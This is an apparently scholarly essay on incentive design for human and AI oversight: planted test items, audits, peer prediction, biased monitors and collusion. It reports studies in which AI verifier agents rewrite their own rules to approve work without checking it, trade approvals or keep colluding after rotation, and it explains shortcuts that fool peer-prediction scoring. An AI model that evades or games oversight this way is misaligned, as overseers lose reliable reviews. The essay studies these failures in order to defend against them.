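All these methods assume that small questions have answers people can recognise. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that this is often false for AI safety research. Its example is assessing whether the next AI system is *scheming*, or pursuing a hidden goal. One question in that assessment might be how relevant an experiment on a different model is. Experts may disagree about this, and splitting the question further may just produce more questions of the same kind.

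Combining the answers is also difficult. Suppose ten studies all suggest that the new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and they all fail when it is wrong, the chance is at least 5%. So even if the 20% estimate is right for every study, a combined assessment that treats the studies as independent would be far too confident.

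The paper suggests borrowing methods from safety engineering to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, though these maps can only include connections that somebody has noticed. It also suggests having AI agents replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. Developers would test the new studies by asking a separate agent to predict the original conclusions from them. Fewer studies would be easier to combine, and people could read them all. Picking the most important existing studies is less attractive, because the result then depends entirely on the system that picks them.

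Defenders of layered oversight have a partial reply. For Christiano and colleagues, splitting a task only has to improve on what one model can do alone, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* agrees that splitting is useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole. This is a good reason to use layers to train better systems, but a weaker reason to trust the layers' conclusions, because a slightly better assessment can still be badly wrong.

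How much this matters depends on whether people can correct the mistake later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through an "aether" until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. A software company can likewise fix most bugs after release. But if developers release a dangerous AI system because of a mistaken assessment, they may not be able to correct the mistake.

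### Can AI systems judge safety research?

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested this kind of judgement directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement between researchers was only 53% before the discussions, and rose to 68% afterwards among preferences they were strongly confident in. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart, so it should contain the clearer cases.

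The highest-scoring model in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have been only slightly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, even though both were among the best models at other work. Guessing could explain almost every model's score.

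Baig and colleagues measured agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models paid too much attention to how closely each addressed it.

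Small differences in overseers' accuracy grow when they narrow down a list in layers. Suppose AI overseers choose one of eight proposals in three knockout rounds, and every comparison is as hard as the ones in this test. If the overseers are 60% accurate, the best proposal wins all three rounds 22% of the time (0.6³). With human judges, who are 77% accurate, it would win 46% of the time. A random choice would pick it 12.5% of the time.

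## Why would an overseer report falsely, and which incentives make honesty pay?

An overseer who can judge an output may not bother to. At the software company, 1% of changes are defective, so a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99% of the time. A diligent reviewer who catches 80% of defects and wrongly rejects 5% of sound changes is right only about 95% of the time. If the company paid reviewers by accuracy, the one who read nothing would earn more than the diligent one.

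### Making it worthwhile to read

The company can change this with planted test items, in this case changes with a known defect, and a penalty for any reviewer who approves one. Let *c* be the effort of reading a change, *F* the penalty, *q* the chance that a careful reader catches a defect, and *t* the share of planted items. A reviewer who approves everything unread loses an average of *tF* per change. A reviewer who reads everything loses *c* + *t*(1 − *q*)*F*. Reading is the cheaper course if

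*t* > *c* / (*qF*)

If reading a change takes one unit of effort, the penalty is 100 units, and careful readers catch 80% of defects, the share of planted items has to exceed 1/80, or 1.25%. The company's reviewers read 2,000 changes each month, so that is 25 planted items, or one or two per reviewer.

The penalty in this example is as unpleasant as a month's work, since each reviewer reads 100 changes a month. Even an honest, diligent reviewer would incur it about once every four months, because such reviewers miss a fifth of the planted defects. If careful readers caught only 39% of defects, as in the experiment with silent defects, the company would need twice as many planted items, and a diligent reviewer would incur about three penalties every two months. A bonus of 100 units for each planted defect caught gives reviewers the same reason to read and seems fairer, though it costs the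 company an average of one unit per change.

The company needs to plant a few items with no defect, or penalize false alarms in some other way, because otherwise a reviewer could pass every test by rejecting everything. Planted items with no defect don't expose a reviewer who approves everything.

Real defects also give people a reason to read, if someone later discovers the ones they missed. If every missed defect came to light and brought the same penalty, the company's 1% defect rate would provide most of the incentive needed, and planted items would only have to supply the remaining 0.25%. Real defects provide less of this incentive as the AI system improves and makes fewer of them.

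### Why attention costs more as AI improves

The rarer an AI system's errors are, the more an employer has to pay people to keep looking for them, according to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton School's summary of a 2025 paper by its researchers Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. Bastani and Cachon call this the "human-AI contracting paradox".

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general result that includes Bastani and Cachon's as a special case. In their model, a worker receives an AI system's answer, which is wrong with probability *p*, and can either submit it as it is or put effort into finding a mistake. That effort changes the final answer only when the AI system is wrong. A worker who earns *R* for each correct answer therefore gains at most *pR* by checking, so *R* has to grow in proportion to 1/*p* to keep that gain the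 same as *p* falls.

In the simplest example, a worker who makes an effort *e* corrects a mistake with probability *e*, at a cost of *e*²/2. If a share *p* of answers start out wrong and the employer pays *R* for each answer that ends up correct, the worker does best by choosing *e* = *pR*. To get an effort of 0.8, the employer has to pay 80 units per correct answer when 1% of answers start out wrong, and 800 when 0.1% do. The employer pays this on almost every task, because almost every answer is correct, although the effort costs the worker only 0.32 units.

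Yin, Su and Li show that pay must grow without limit as errors become rarer under any rule that depends only on accuracy, including spot checks of ordinary tasks and comparisons with other workers. But their lower bound on pay across all such rules rises much more slowly than 1/*p*. For workers who don't mind risk, it only doubles when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, whereas a flat rate per correct answer has to rise a hundredfold. A well-designed accuracy scheme might therefore be far cheaper than a flat rate.

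The result also assumes that an employer can't fine workers. A fine of 80 units for each missed mistake would produce the same effort as a payment of 80 for each correct answer, and the employer would rarely collect it. But the fine would still have to rise to 800 and then 8,000 as errors became rarer, and few workers would accept a job on those terms.

Planted items avoid the paradox because the employer decides how common they are. In the version Yin, Su and Li propose, the AI assistant deliberately gives a wrong answer on a small share of tasks, and workers earn a bonus for correcting it. In the simple example, effort equals the share of planted items times the bonus. If 5% of items are planted and the bonus is 16 units, effort is 0.8 and the bonuses cost 0.64 units per task, however reliable the AI system is.

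Planted items work only if people can't tell them from ordinary ones. An employer can make them by altering correct AI answers, which is easy to do in bulk, but the mistakes may look artificial. Reusing the system's own past mistakes is more convincing, but a reliable system makes few of them. Planted items also take up time that people could spend on real work. When Yin, Su and Li use labels to estimate an average, the best share of planted items is about 6% if the basic payment is one unit per task and the bonus is 16.

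The method cost about 80% less on survey answers and about 70% less on protein data than other ways of reaching the same precision. These savings come from a simulation in which workers followed the assumed effort formula. Real people might respond more weakly to a bonus they rarely see, or might care about doing the job well without one.

Even with honest reviewers, the benefit of reading falls as defects become rarer. If a fraction *p* of changes are defective and a missed defect costs the company *L*, a reviewer who catches 80% of defects saves it an average of 0.8*pL* per change. If reading a change costs one unit, *L* must exceed 125 units for reading to be worthwhile when 1% of changes are defective, and 1,250 units when 0.1% are. When defects are that rare, a company could reasonably stop reading routine changes and keep its reviewers for the ones that could do serious harm.

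Wharton lists some less attractive responses, such as delaying the adoption of better AI or preferring a less reliable system that keeps people alert. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters, provides some experimental support for the second. Recruiters with low-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, mainly among the more experienced. Still, planted items can keep reviewers alert without reaching customers, so it makes little sense to add defects to the software for that purpose.

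A better option is AI whose failures are predictable. In the earlier example, 12.4% of the changes the scorer flagged were defective, and for flagged changes the payment needed for an effort of 0.8 falls from 80 units to about 6.5. But reviewers also have to trust the scorer. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how workers' mistaken beliefs about AI ability affect their effort, and therefore whether a better system improves joint results.

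Thorough work takes computing power, which can give AI overseers a reason to skimp even though they don't get bored. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) treats an AI agent as if it maximised its pay minus the cost of doing the task, which partly means treating the agent as the company that sells it. As preliminary evidence, it cites changes that made Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, more frugal in deciding how much work to put into each task. A company that buys AI reviews at a fixed price therefore has much the same reason to plant test items as one that employs human reviewers.

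### When a heavier penalty mainly reduces auditing

Auditing at a fixed rate can deter misconduct, but an auditor who can choose how often to audit will do so less as misconduct becomes rarer, because most audits then find nothing.

Economists call this an inspection game. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a "solver", an AI model that answers questions, and an "auditor", a second model that decides whether to have an answer checked.

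Suppose that the solver gains *g* from a persuasive but wrong answer and loses *F* if an audit exposes it. The auditor earns *B* for exposing a wrong answer, pays *c* for every audit, and loses *f* for challenging a good answer. If the auditor audits with probability *a*, the solver gains nothing by misbehaving when *aF* = *g*. If the solver behaves well with probability *h*, the auditor gains nothing by auditing more or less when (1 − *h*)*B* = *c* + *hf*. The game is in equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, when

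*a* = *g* / *F*

*h* = (*B* − *c*) / (*B* + *f*)

The penalty, *F*, doesn't appear in the second formula. If *g* is 2, *F* is 20, *B* is 10, *c* is 1 and *f* is 2, the auditor checks 10% of answers and the solver behaves well 75% of the time. Doubling the penalty to 40 halves the audit rate to 5% but leaves the solver's behaviour at 75%. The share of all answers that are both bad and unaudited therefore rises slightly, from 22.5% to 23.75%.

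A heavier penalty discourages the solver at first. The auditor then finds fewer bad answers, so it audits less often until misbehaviour is as profitable as before. The political scientist George Tsebelis applied this reasoning to crime in his 1990 article *Penalty has no impact on crime*.

To improve the solver's behaviour, the principal has to change the auditor's rewards. If the reward for exposing a bad answer rises from 10 to 40, the solver behaves well 93% of the time. Making audits cheaper also helps. Less reliable audits have to be more frequent. If an audit exposes 80% of bad answers and wrongly condemns 10% of good ones, the auditor has to audit 14.3% of answers to keep the solver indifferent, instead of the 10% needed when audits make no errors.

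Models in training may never settle at this equilibrium. When the solver misbehaves, training pushes the auditor to audit more. The solver then learns to behave better, the auditor learns to audit less, and the solver starts misbehaving again. The equilibrium may also be undesirable, since a principal would prefer a well-behaved solver that needs hardly any auditing. Agarwal and colleagues argue that, because the two models adjust only gradually, the principal can keep them near that state by changing the rewards as they learn.

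They tried this with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model that writes code. The solver could submit a program or decline the problem. The auditor could write one test to try to make the program fail, or accept the program. Before each of the 80 training rounds, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, based on how well earlier choices had served the principal. The principal scored a correct program that the auditor accepted as 1, an exposed mistake as 0.5, declining as 0.1, a false alarm as −0.3 and an unnoticed mistake as −1.

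Agarwal and colleagues count any wrong program the solver submits as a hallucination. On problems outside the training set, adaptive rewards reduced hallucinations from 61.9% to 28.6% of all attempts and refusals. That final rate was 52% lower than the 59.8% reached by the best of the alternatives, which kept one set of rewards throughout.

Part of this improvement came from declining more problems. On 400 tasks from another coding test, LiveCodeBench, the solver submitted wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% for a model trained with a fixed right-or-wrong reward. The programs it submitted were more often correct, but it solved fewer problems overall. It also declined so many that it scored worse on the principal's scale than before training. Declining this often may still be worthwhile where a wrong answer does real damage, although the principal's scale was already supposed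 to account for that damage.

The evidence for adaptive rewards is also limited to one training run per method, on tasks where running the program shows whether it works. The experiment didn't vary the penalty on its own, so it doesn't test the prediction that a heavier penalty would leave behaviour unchanged.

### Rewarding agreement when nobody knows the answer

Planted items and audits both need someone who knows the right verdict, and finding it can take a lot of work. Bohren and Kravitz give the example of workers who label images, where checking a label takes as much effort as making one. They propose hiring several workers for the same task and using the relationship between the workers' answers to discourage laziness. This is the idea behind *peer prediction*, which rewards overseers according to how their reports relate to other people's.

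Paying reviewers simply to agree with each other would be a mistake. Suppose two of the software company's reviewers read the same change, and each independently catches 80% of defects and wrongly rejects 5% of sound changes. Because defects are so rare, a reviewer who finds an apparent defect knows it is probably a false alarm. In that case, the other reviewer will reject the change only 15.4% of the time, so a reviewer who wants to agree does better to approve the change and not report the finding.

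Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser solved this problem in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Their method treats each report as a forecast of what another person will report. In the example, "reject" becomes a forecast that the other reviewer will reject the change with probability 15.4%, and "approve" becomes a forecast of 5.2%. The company then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest average score to people who state their true probability. One such rule is

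score = 1 − (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the other reviewer rejects the change and 0 otherwise. A reviewer who has found a defect now does better by saying so, even though the other reviewer will probably disagree.

Honest reporting is an equilibrium here, but not the only one. If all reviewers approve everything without reading it, each "approve" is an excellent forecast and scores 0.997. Honest reviewers average 0.946 because their verdicts are harder to predict, and they also have to do the reading. Approving everything is an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which reports match but contain no information about the work. Another practical weakness is that the company must know how reviewers' verdicts are related before it can turn them into forecasts.

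*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) presents a method that removes the advantage of approving everything. It rewards two reviewers for agreeing on a shared item and subtracts the rate at which their answers to different items match. Reviewers who approve everything always agree on the shared item, but their answers to different items match just as often, so they earn nothing.

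In the example, honest reviewers agree on 90.3% of shared changes, while their verdicts on unrelated changes would match 89.2% of the time. The difference is only 1.1 percentage points, so the company has to multiply it by about 90 to cover one unit of reading effort. If only 0.1% of changes were defective, the multiplier would be about 890, so this method too becomes more expensive as AI improves. A reviewer whose colleagues aren't reading still has no reason to read, because nobody can agree with random or constant verdicts more often than chance.

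### Shortcuts that everyone can see

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown made a more damaging criticism in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016). Besides working carefully or giving the same answer every time, overseers can base their verdicts on something easy to see, such as the length of a student's essay. If several overseers do this, their answers match on the same item and differ between items, which is the pattern peer prediction rewards.

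For instance, the reviewers might all reject the longest 5% of changes and approve the rest. They would always agree on a shared change, while their verdicts on unrelated changes would match 90.5% of the time. With the multiplier of 90, each reviewer would earn about 8.5 units per change for checking only its length. Honest reviewers would earn about one unit per change, which would only just compensate them for the effort of reading it.

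Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown then asked whether some access to the truth could fix peer prediction. They compared several peer-prediction methods, with added spot checks, to a simpler scheme that checks some reports against a trusted evaluation and pays a fixed amount for the rest. The simpler scheme gave stronger guarantees and needed fewer trusted evaluations.

The example shows why extra rewards can make things worse. Suppose the company plants defects and penalizes reviewers 100 units for each one they miss, and that a change's length is unrelated to whether it is defective. Careful readers catch 80% of the planted defects and people who look only at length catch 5%, so those who look only at length lose 75 units more per planted item on average. Without peer prediction, a planted share of 1.3% is enough to make reading the better choice. With peer prediction, the company also has to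 outweigh the 8.5 units that the shortcut earns, and the required share rises to 11.4%.

This is a strong argument against adding peer prediction where a company can use planted items or have a trusted person check a few verdicts. The argument is weaker where nobody can establish the truth, because a spot check is then just another opinion. Even there, a principal should worry about overseers taking the same shortcuts, especially AI overseers, whose errors are often correlated even when they don't collude.

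Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, adapted peer prediction to AI evaluators. They ask a model whether two summaries describe the same source, rather than which summary is better. The score is the share of matching pairs the model recognises, plus the share of mismatched pairs it recognises, minus one. A model that recognises 90% of matching pairs and 80% of mismatched pairs scores 0.7, while random guessing scores zero.

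The method relies on a theorem from information theory. Altering a report without using new information about the source can't strengthen its statistical relationship with someone else's report. An agent therefore can't expect to gain by distorting what it knows. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that this protection can fail if agents add shared but unhelpful material to their reports, which is another form of the shortcut problem.

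The tests covered ten subject areas and included responses altered to fool an evaluator. Under these attacks, the method ranked a pair of faithful responses above a pair with one problematic response 70% to 77% of the time. AI judges of quality did so 54% to 67% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. These results show that the method's scores help separate good reports from bad ones, but the tests did not measure whether AI overseers become more honest when their rewards depend on those scores.

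There is some evidence that peer scoring can encourage honesty. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) describes an experiment by Qiu and others in which training on peer scores recovered most of the accuracy that a model had lost through training in deception. The paper also proves that peer scoring can, in theory, produce any behaviour the agents are capable of. The proof allows arbitrarily large rewards, which is more realistic for an AI system than for an employee. It also requires each kind of agent to have different beliefs about the others, and the designer to know what those beliefs are.

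### A weak monitor with a bias of its own

An overseer may check the outputs and still prefer the wrong outcome. This could happen if a company used a small, well-understood model to oversee a more capable one, and training had left both with slightly wrong goals.

Bergemann and colleagues study a simple version of this problem. A strong system has to set a dial, and the right setting, *θ*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The strong system can see *θ* but favours a setting that is too high by *b*. A weak monitor can't see *θ* but knows *b*, perhaps from reading the strong system's reasoning. The monitor has its own bias and favours a setting that is too high by *w*. If either bias is negative, the favoured setting is too low. The human's loss is the square of the distance between the actual setting and *θ*.

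The human can give the monitor three levels of power:

- With *permissions*, the monitor either lets the strong system choose freely or fixes the dial at ½.
- With *delegation*, the monitor decides which settings to allow. It might cap the dial at 0.7, for example.
- With *rewards*, the monitor can attach a reward or penalty to every setting. It can then cancel the strong system's bias and replace it with its own, so that the dial always ends up at *θ* + *w*.

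The table shows the human's average loss under their formulas when the monitor's bias is 0.1.

| | Permissions | Delegation | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong system has no bias | 0 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Strong system has a bias of 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.010 |

Giving the monitor more power only makes things worse if the strong system has no bias, because the monitor uses that power to move the dial towards its own preference. It is worthwhile if the strong system is badly biased, because the monitor's bias is smaller. With these numbers, permissions are best if the strong system has less than a 9% chance of being biased, delegation is best between 9% and 12%, and rewards are best above 12%.

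The human can do better than any of these by restricting which rewards the monitor may choose. The monitor reports the strong system's bias, and each report triggers a fixed set of rewards. Between 0 and 1, the rewards exactly cancel the reported bias. If the report is true, the strong system chooses *θ* and the human loses nothing.

With only this part of the scheme, a monitor with a bias of 0.1 would lie. If the strong system's bias were 0.3, the monitor would report 0.2, leaving the strong system with a bias of 0.1, the same as the monitor's. Bergemann and colleagues prevent this by also allowing two extreme settings, such as 1.8 and −0.8. They choose the rewards so that the strong system picks an extreme setting only when its remaining bias would otherwise push its choice above 1 or below 0. A true report leaves no remaining bias, so the strong system almost never picks an extreme setting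 after one.

After the false report of 0.2, the monitor gets its favourite setting whenever *θ* is below 0.9. In the other 10% of cases the dial jumps to 1.8, far above anything the monitor wants. The monitor's average loss is 0.056, compared with 0.01 if it tells the truth. To set this up, the human only needs to know an upper limit on the size of the monitor's bias, because sufficiently extreme settings deter every monitor within that limit.

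The result depends on assumptions that would often fail in practice. The monitor has to know the strong system's bias exactly. If the bias were 0.3 and the monitor honestly reported 0.25, the dial would jump to 1.8 in 5% of cases and the human's average loss would be 0.036. Under the ordinary rewards scheme, the same mistake would lead to a loss of at most 0.023, even if the monitor pursued its own bias. The strong system also has to respond precisely to the rewards, and its bias has to be a constant shift along a single scale, which is hard to picture for something like a hidden security flaw.

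The human must also be willing to let the extreme settings take effect. A company could accept a few badly chosen server settings to keep a monitor honest, but it couldn't let an agent delete customers' records for that. Finally, the threat works only on a monitor that cares where the dial ends up. A monitor that only wanted to save effort could report the same bias every time without looking, so the company would still need planted test items to find out whether it had done the work.

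## What happens when overseers collude with one another or with those they check?

Bonuses and penalties can give a reviewer a reason to read the work, but they may not be enough to make the reviewer report a fault if somebody will pay more for silence. A contractor whose code is about to fail review has a motive to pay, and two reviewers who would both rather not read the work can agree to skip it.

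### The price of silence

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses a hierarchy of a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The agent does the work, the supervisor observes something about its quality, and the principal relies on the supervisor's report. In one example, a production engineer inspects a sample of a worker's pieces and can understate how many are faulty.

If the principal could see every payment between the supervisor and the worker, a fixed wage would be enough to keep the supervisor honest, and the principal could base the worker's pay on the supervisor's reports. This arrangement fails when the worker can pay the supervisor secretly. The worker loses money when the supervisor reports faults, so both can gain if the supervisor reports none and the worker shares the money saved. If the principal has no other information about quality, employing the supervisor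 then has no benefit.

In Tirole's 1986 model, the supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it. The principal can therefore deter collusion by paying the supervisor for each reported fault, as long as the reward at least matches what the supervisor could gain from a bribe. Suppose the agent gains 50 from concealing a fault, and secret favours are worth half as much to the supervisor as they cost the agent. The agent will spend at most 50, so the supervisor will receive at most 25, and a reward of 25 is enough to make silence unprofitable. If 1% of outputs are faulty and the supervisor catches 80% of the faults, a reward of 25 costs the principal an average of 0.2 per output.

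The scheme is workable because side payments lose some of their value on the way. If they lost nothing, the reward would have to be 50, as much as the agent loses when the fault comes to light. The pair would then lose nothing overall from a fault, and with any higher reward they could profit by creating faults and sharing the proceeds.

Heavier penalties make collusion harder to prevent, because an agent with more to lose will pay a larger bribe for an overseer's silence. If the agent stood to lose 100 instead of 50, the overseer's reward for reporting would have to double too. Tirole concludes that collusion limits how strong an organisation's incentives can be. Long working relationships also help people return secret favours, which may be one reason organisations use outside consultants and move officials between posts.

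A principal can save money by making supervisors compete. Suppose two supervisors hold the same evidence and only the first to report it earns a reward. To keep both silent, the agent has to outbid the reward twice, and half of each payment is still lost, so a reward of 12.5 is enough. Competition authorities use a similar race among the conspirators themselves. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe how the truck maker MAN escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission. The other members' fines totaled €2.93 billion.

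All of this depends on evidence that is hard to fake. A reviewer can prove that code crashes by running it. If the company also paid for opinions that a design was poor, reviewers could earn money from false accusations, or from threatening to make them.

### What AI systems can offer each other

An AI agent and its AI overseer can collude without money by trading approvals of each other's work, which raises both their scores if they earn rewards for accepted work. They may also collude without any trade if training has given them the same wrong goal, because hiding a fault in the agent's work then serves the overseer's goal too. If concealment is worth 40 to the overseer, the reward for reporting the fault has to exceed 40 even if the agent offers nothing.

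Losses on side payments may also be a weaker safeguard against collusion between AI systems. AISI points out that these systems might be able to show one another some of their code or reasoning, which would make their promises more credible than people's. Less of each side payment would then be lost, and the reward needed to deter collusion would rise towards the agent's full gain.

Principals can also use penalties other than money. Idowu and colleagues list lower rewards in training, the loss of tools or communication channels, and exclusion from valuable work. They cite a simulation in which pricing programs learned to collude, and a large enough penalty for charging more than the market average almost eliminated the collusion. But it can be hard to tell which agent caused the coordination, and a developer can replace a punished agent with a slightly altered copy that has a clean record.

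### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that a principal can break up such an arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The plants chose the auditors and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, they changed the rules in several ways:

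- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within a limit. In response, the plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

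Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. This suggests the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. The experiment can't show which change helped most, because the researchers introduced the changes together.

The lesson for AI oversight is that a supplier of coding agents shouldn't choose or pay for the system that reviews the agents' work. Back-checks also suit a principal with little time, since they cover only a sample of the verdicts.

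### Strangers who trade good reviews

Academic peer review has a similar problem, except that the reviewers are also authors. The largest machine learning conferences receive more than 20,000 papers at a time, so software assigns the reviewers, partly based on their "bids" for the papers they want to review. Groups of researchers who know one another have abused this by bidding on one another's papers and giving them high scores.

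*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes people who make the same deal with strangers they meet on public platforms. In theory, these deals should collapse. Suppose that an inflated review is worth 10 to the author who receives it, and that the reviewer who writes it loses 2 through effort and the risk of punishment. A reviewer who has received a partner's paper gains nothing by accepting that loss, because the partner decides separately what to write in return. Both can foresee this, so neither should bother to make the deal. Raising the value of an inflated review from 10 to 1,000 wouldn't change the argument.

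The deals survive because the same people meet repeatedly. Conference deadlines recur every few months, authors can read the reviews they receive, and the recruitment group remembers who kept their word. If anyone who cheats loses all future deals, giving up 2 now protects a net gain of 8 in every later round. In this simple version, keeping the promise is worthwhile if the next round matters at least 20% as much as the current one. Language models lower that threshold because they make convincing false reviews easier to write.

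In Xing and Brian's simulated conference, a two-person deal raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.2 percentage points. Colluders displaced 70 honest papers, but the average quality of accepted papers hardly changed, so no one could have detected the collusion from the conference's published statistics. None of the detectors tested worked well against colluders who tried to hide.

Random assignment reduces the chance that partners get each other's papers and makes it harder for them to tell who broke a promise. Suppose half of all partners never place the bid they promised, and nobody gets a paper without bidding. If a bid succeeds 90% of the time, there is a 91% chance that a partner who doesn't get the paper cheated. If the conference caps the success rate at 30%, that probability falls to 59%, which is a poor basis for punishing anyone.

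Random assignment matches papers with less suitable reviewers. Xing and Brian cite earlier work that put the loss in assignment quality at 5% to 15%. At the software company, choosing at random among all 20 reviewers would give an author only a 5% chance of getting a particular friend, but it would also send many changes to people who don't know that part of the program. Choosing at random among the few qualified reviewers is a compromise, though if the friend is one of three, the author has a one-in-three chance of getting them.

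### How collusion gets past the other methods

Test items with planted defects reveal reviewers who don't read the work, but may miss those who do favours. A reviewer could catch every planted defect and still approve anything a friend submits. To detect this, the company has to plant some of the defects in items that appear to come from the friend.

Peer prediction is more vulnerable to collusion because it rewards overseers for matching reports, whether they observed the same thing or agreed to lie. Overseers who decide together in advance which outputs to reject can collect the payment without reading them.

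Debate offers some protection against collusion because it is zero-sum, so the two debaters can't both gain within a single debate. Over many debates, however, two evenly matched debaters each win half the time whether they argue in earnest or take turns giving in. If both are trying to make the judge believe something false, they can take turns without lowering either one's win rate. Planted questions with known answers could show whether debaters let false claims pass.

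Layers of overseers are vulnerable when overseers in adjacent layers coordinate. Comparing a summary with the reports beneath it won't reveal a missing warning if the overseers who wrote those reports also left it out. People therefore need to compare some high-level summaries directly with the original code changes.

### Collusion or a shared blind spot?

Two overseers who approve the same bad output may have coordinated, or they may both have missed the fault, and the two cases need different remedies. Separating two copies of a model won't help if neither can recognise a security hole, and retraining them to recognise it won't help if they already see it and deliberately don't report it.

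Showing an overseer the same faulty output under different names can help distinguish a blind spot from a favour. The name shouldn't matter if the overseer has a blind spot for that kind of fault, but its verdict should change with the name if it is doing someone a favour. This test isn't conclusive, because an honest overseer may also check less carefully when the name belongs to someone with a good record, and an overseer that wants to hide every AI system's faults would treat all of them alike.

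Cutting off communication doesn't guarantee that overseers won't collude, either. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites earlier research finding that models from the same family are more likely to settle on the same choice even when they can't exchange messages. Two copies of a model might therefore follow the same harmful plan without discussing it. AISI's list of open problems includes what "independent" should mean for AI models that are supposed to check one another.

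### How AI verifiers learn to approve without checking

Collusion can also develop between AI systems that start out following the rules. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) designed a game in which two agents work together for ten rounds. In each round, each agent completes a task and then judges the other's work. An agent may accept the work only after receiving its complete log, which is thousands of characters long. But the agents can send each other only about 1,000 characters, so the rule always requires them to reject the work.

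In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain why agents stop following this rule. After each round, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the true quality of the work, and they earn ten points for each match. If 87% of the work is correct, accepting it unseen earns 8.7 points on average, while following the rule earns 1.3. An agent that follows the rule repeatedly learns that its verdicts were wrong, so it writes itself a note relaxing the rule and starts to accept. This happened in 93.6% of runs across the ten models in the original study.

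Blind acceptance becomes harder to deter as agents improve. Suppose a correct verdict earns one point and a wrong one loses one. The extra penalty for accepting bad work must then exceed about 11 points to make blind acceptance unprofitable when 87% of the work is correct, and 196 points when 99% is correct.

Agents that give up on an impossible rule after being punished for following it still leave the principal with unearned approvals, some of them mistaken, though "collusion" may be a harsh word for what they do. In one test with Qwen3.6-27B, 10.5% of all verdicts accepted incorrect work.

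Luo and colleagues trained this model with rewards that depended on evidence. The model lost a point for accepting without the log, but there was no penalty for rejecting without it. With the log, it gained a point for a correct verdict and lost a point for a wrong one. The agents also received rewards for doing their own tasks well, because their work got worse without those rewards.

Before training, both agents accepted the work without the log in 65% of rounds. After training, they did so in 1%, and they solved about as many tasks as before. When paired with an untrained partner, a trained agent still accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts. When the complete log arrived, trained agents accepted the work as often as untrained ones, so they hadn't simply learned to reject everything.

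The remedy was less complete in a version of the game where agents could send the whole log. Trained agents still accepted correct work without a verified log in 33% of verdicts, down from 47.5%. Some of these verdicts were counted only because the automatic check didn't recognise complete logs with altered formatting. The method also needs a reliable way to confirm that evidence has arrived. A program can confirm that a log has arrived, but it can't easily check whether a reviewer has understood a code change.

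### Breaking up a pair that already colludes

Cahyono used a similar game to study what ends collusion. Cahyono saved the histories of 45 colluding pairs, 15 for each of three models, and resumed each history under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted work without the required log.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
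| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop and a new agent replaces one of the pair | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewards stop and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for replacing one agent are misleading, because the remaining agent kept accepting unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. The two never both accepted only because the newcomer followed the rule. If the rewards continued, the newcomer often learned to accept unverified work too. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five rounds in half of the runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs when both agents were new. Using a newcomer from a different company didn't prevent this. Rotating staff, a common defence against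 human corruption, may therefore do little for AI overseers unless the principal also removes the incentive and clears the memory of those who stay.

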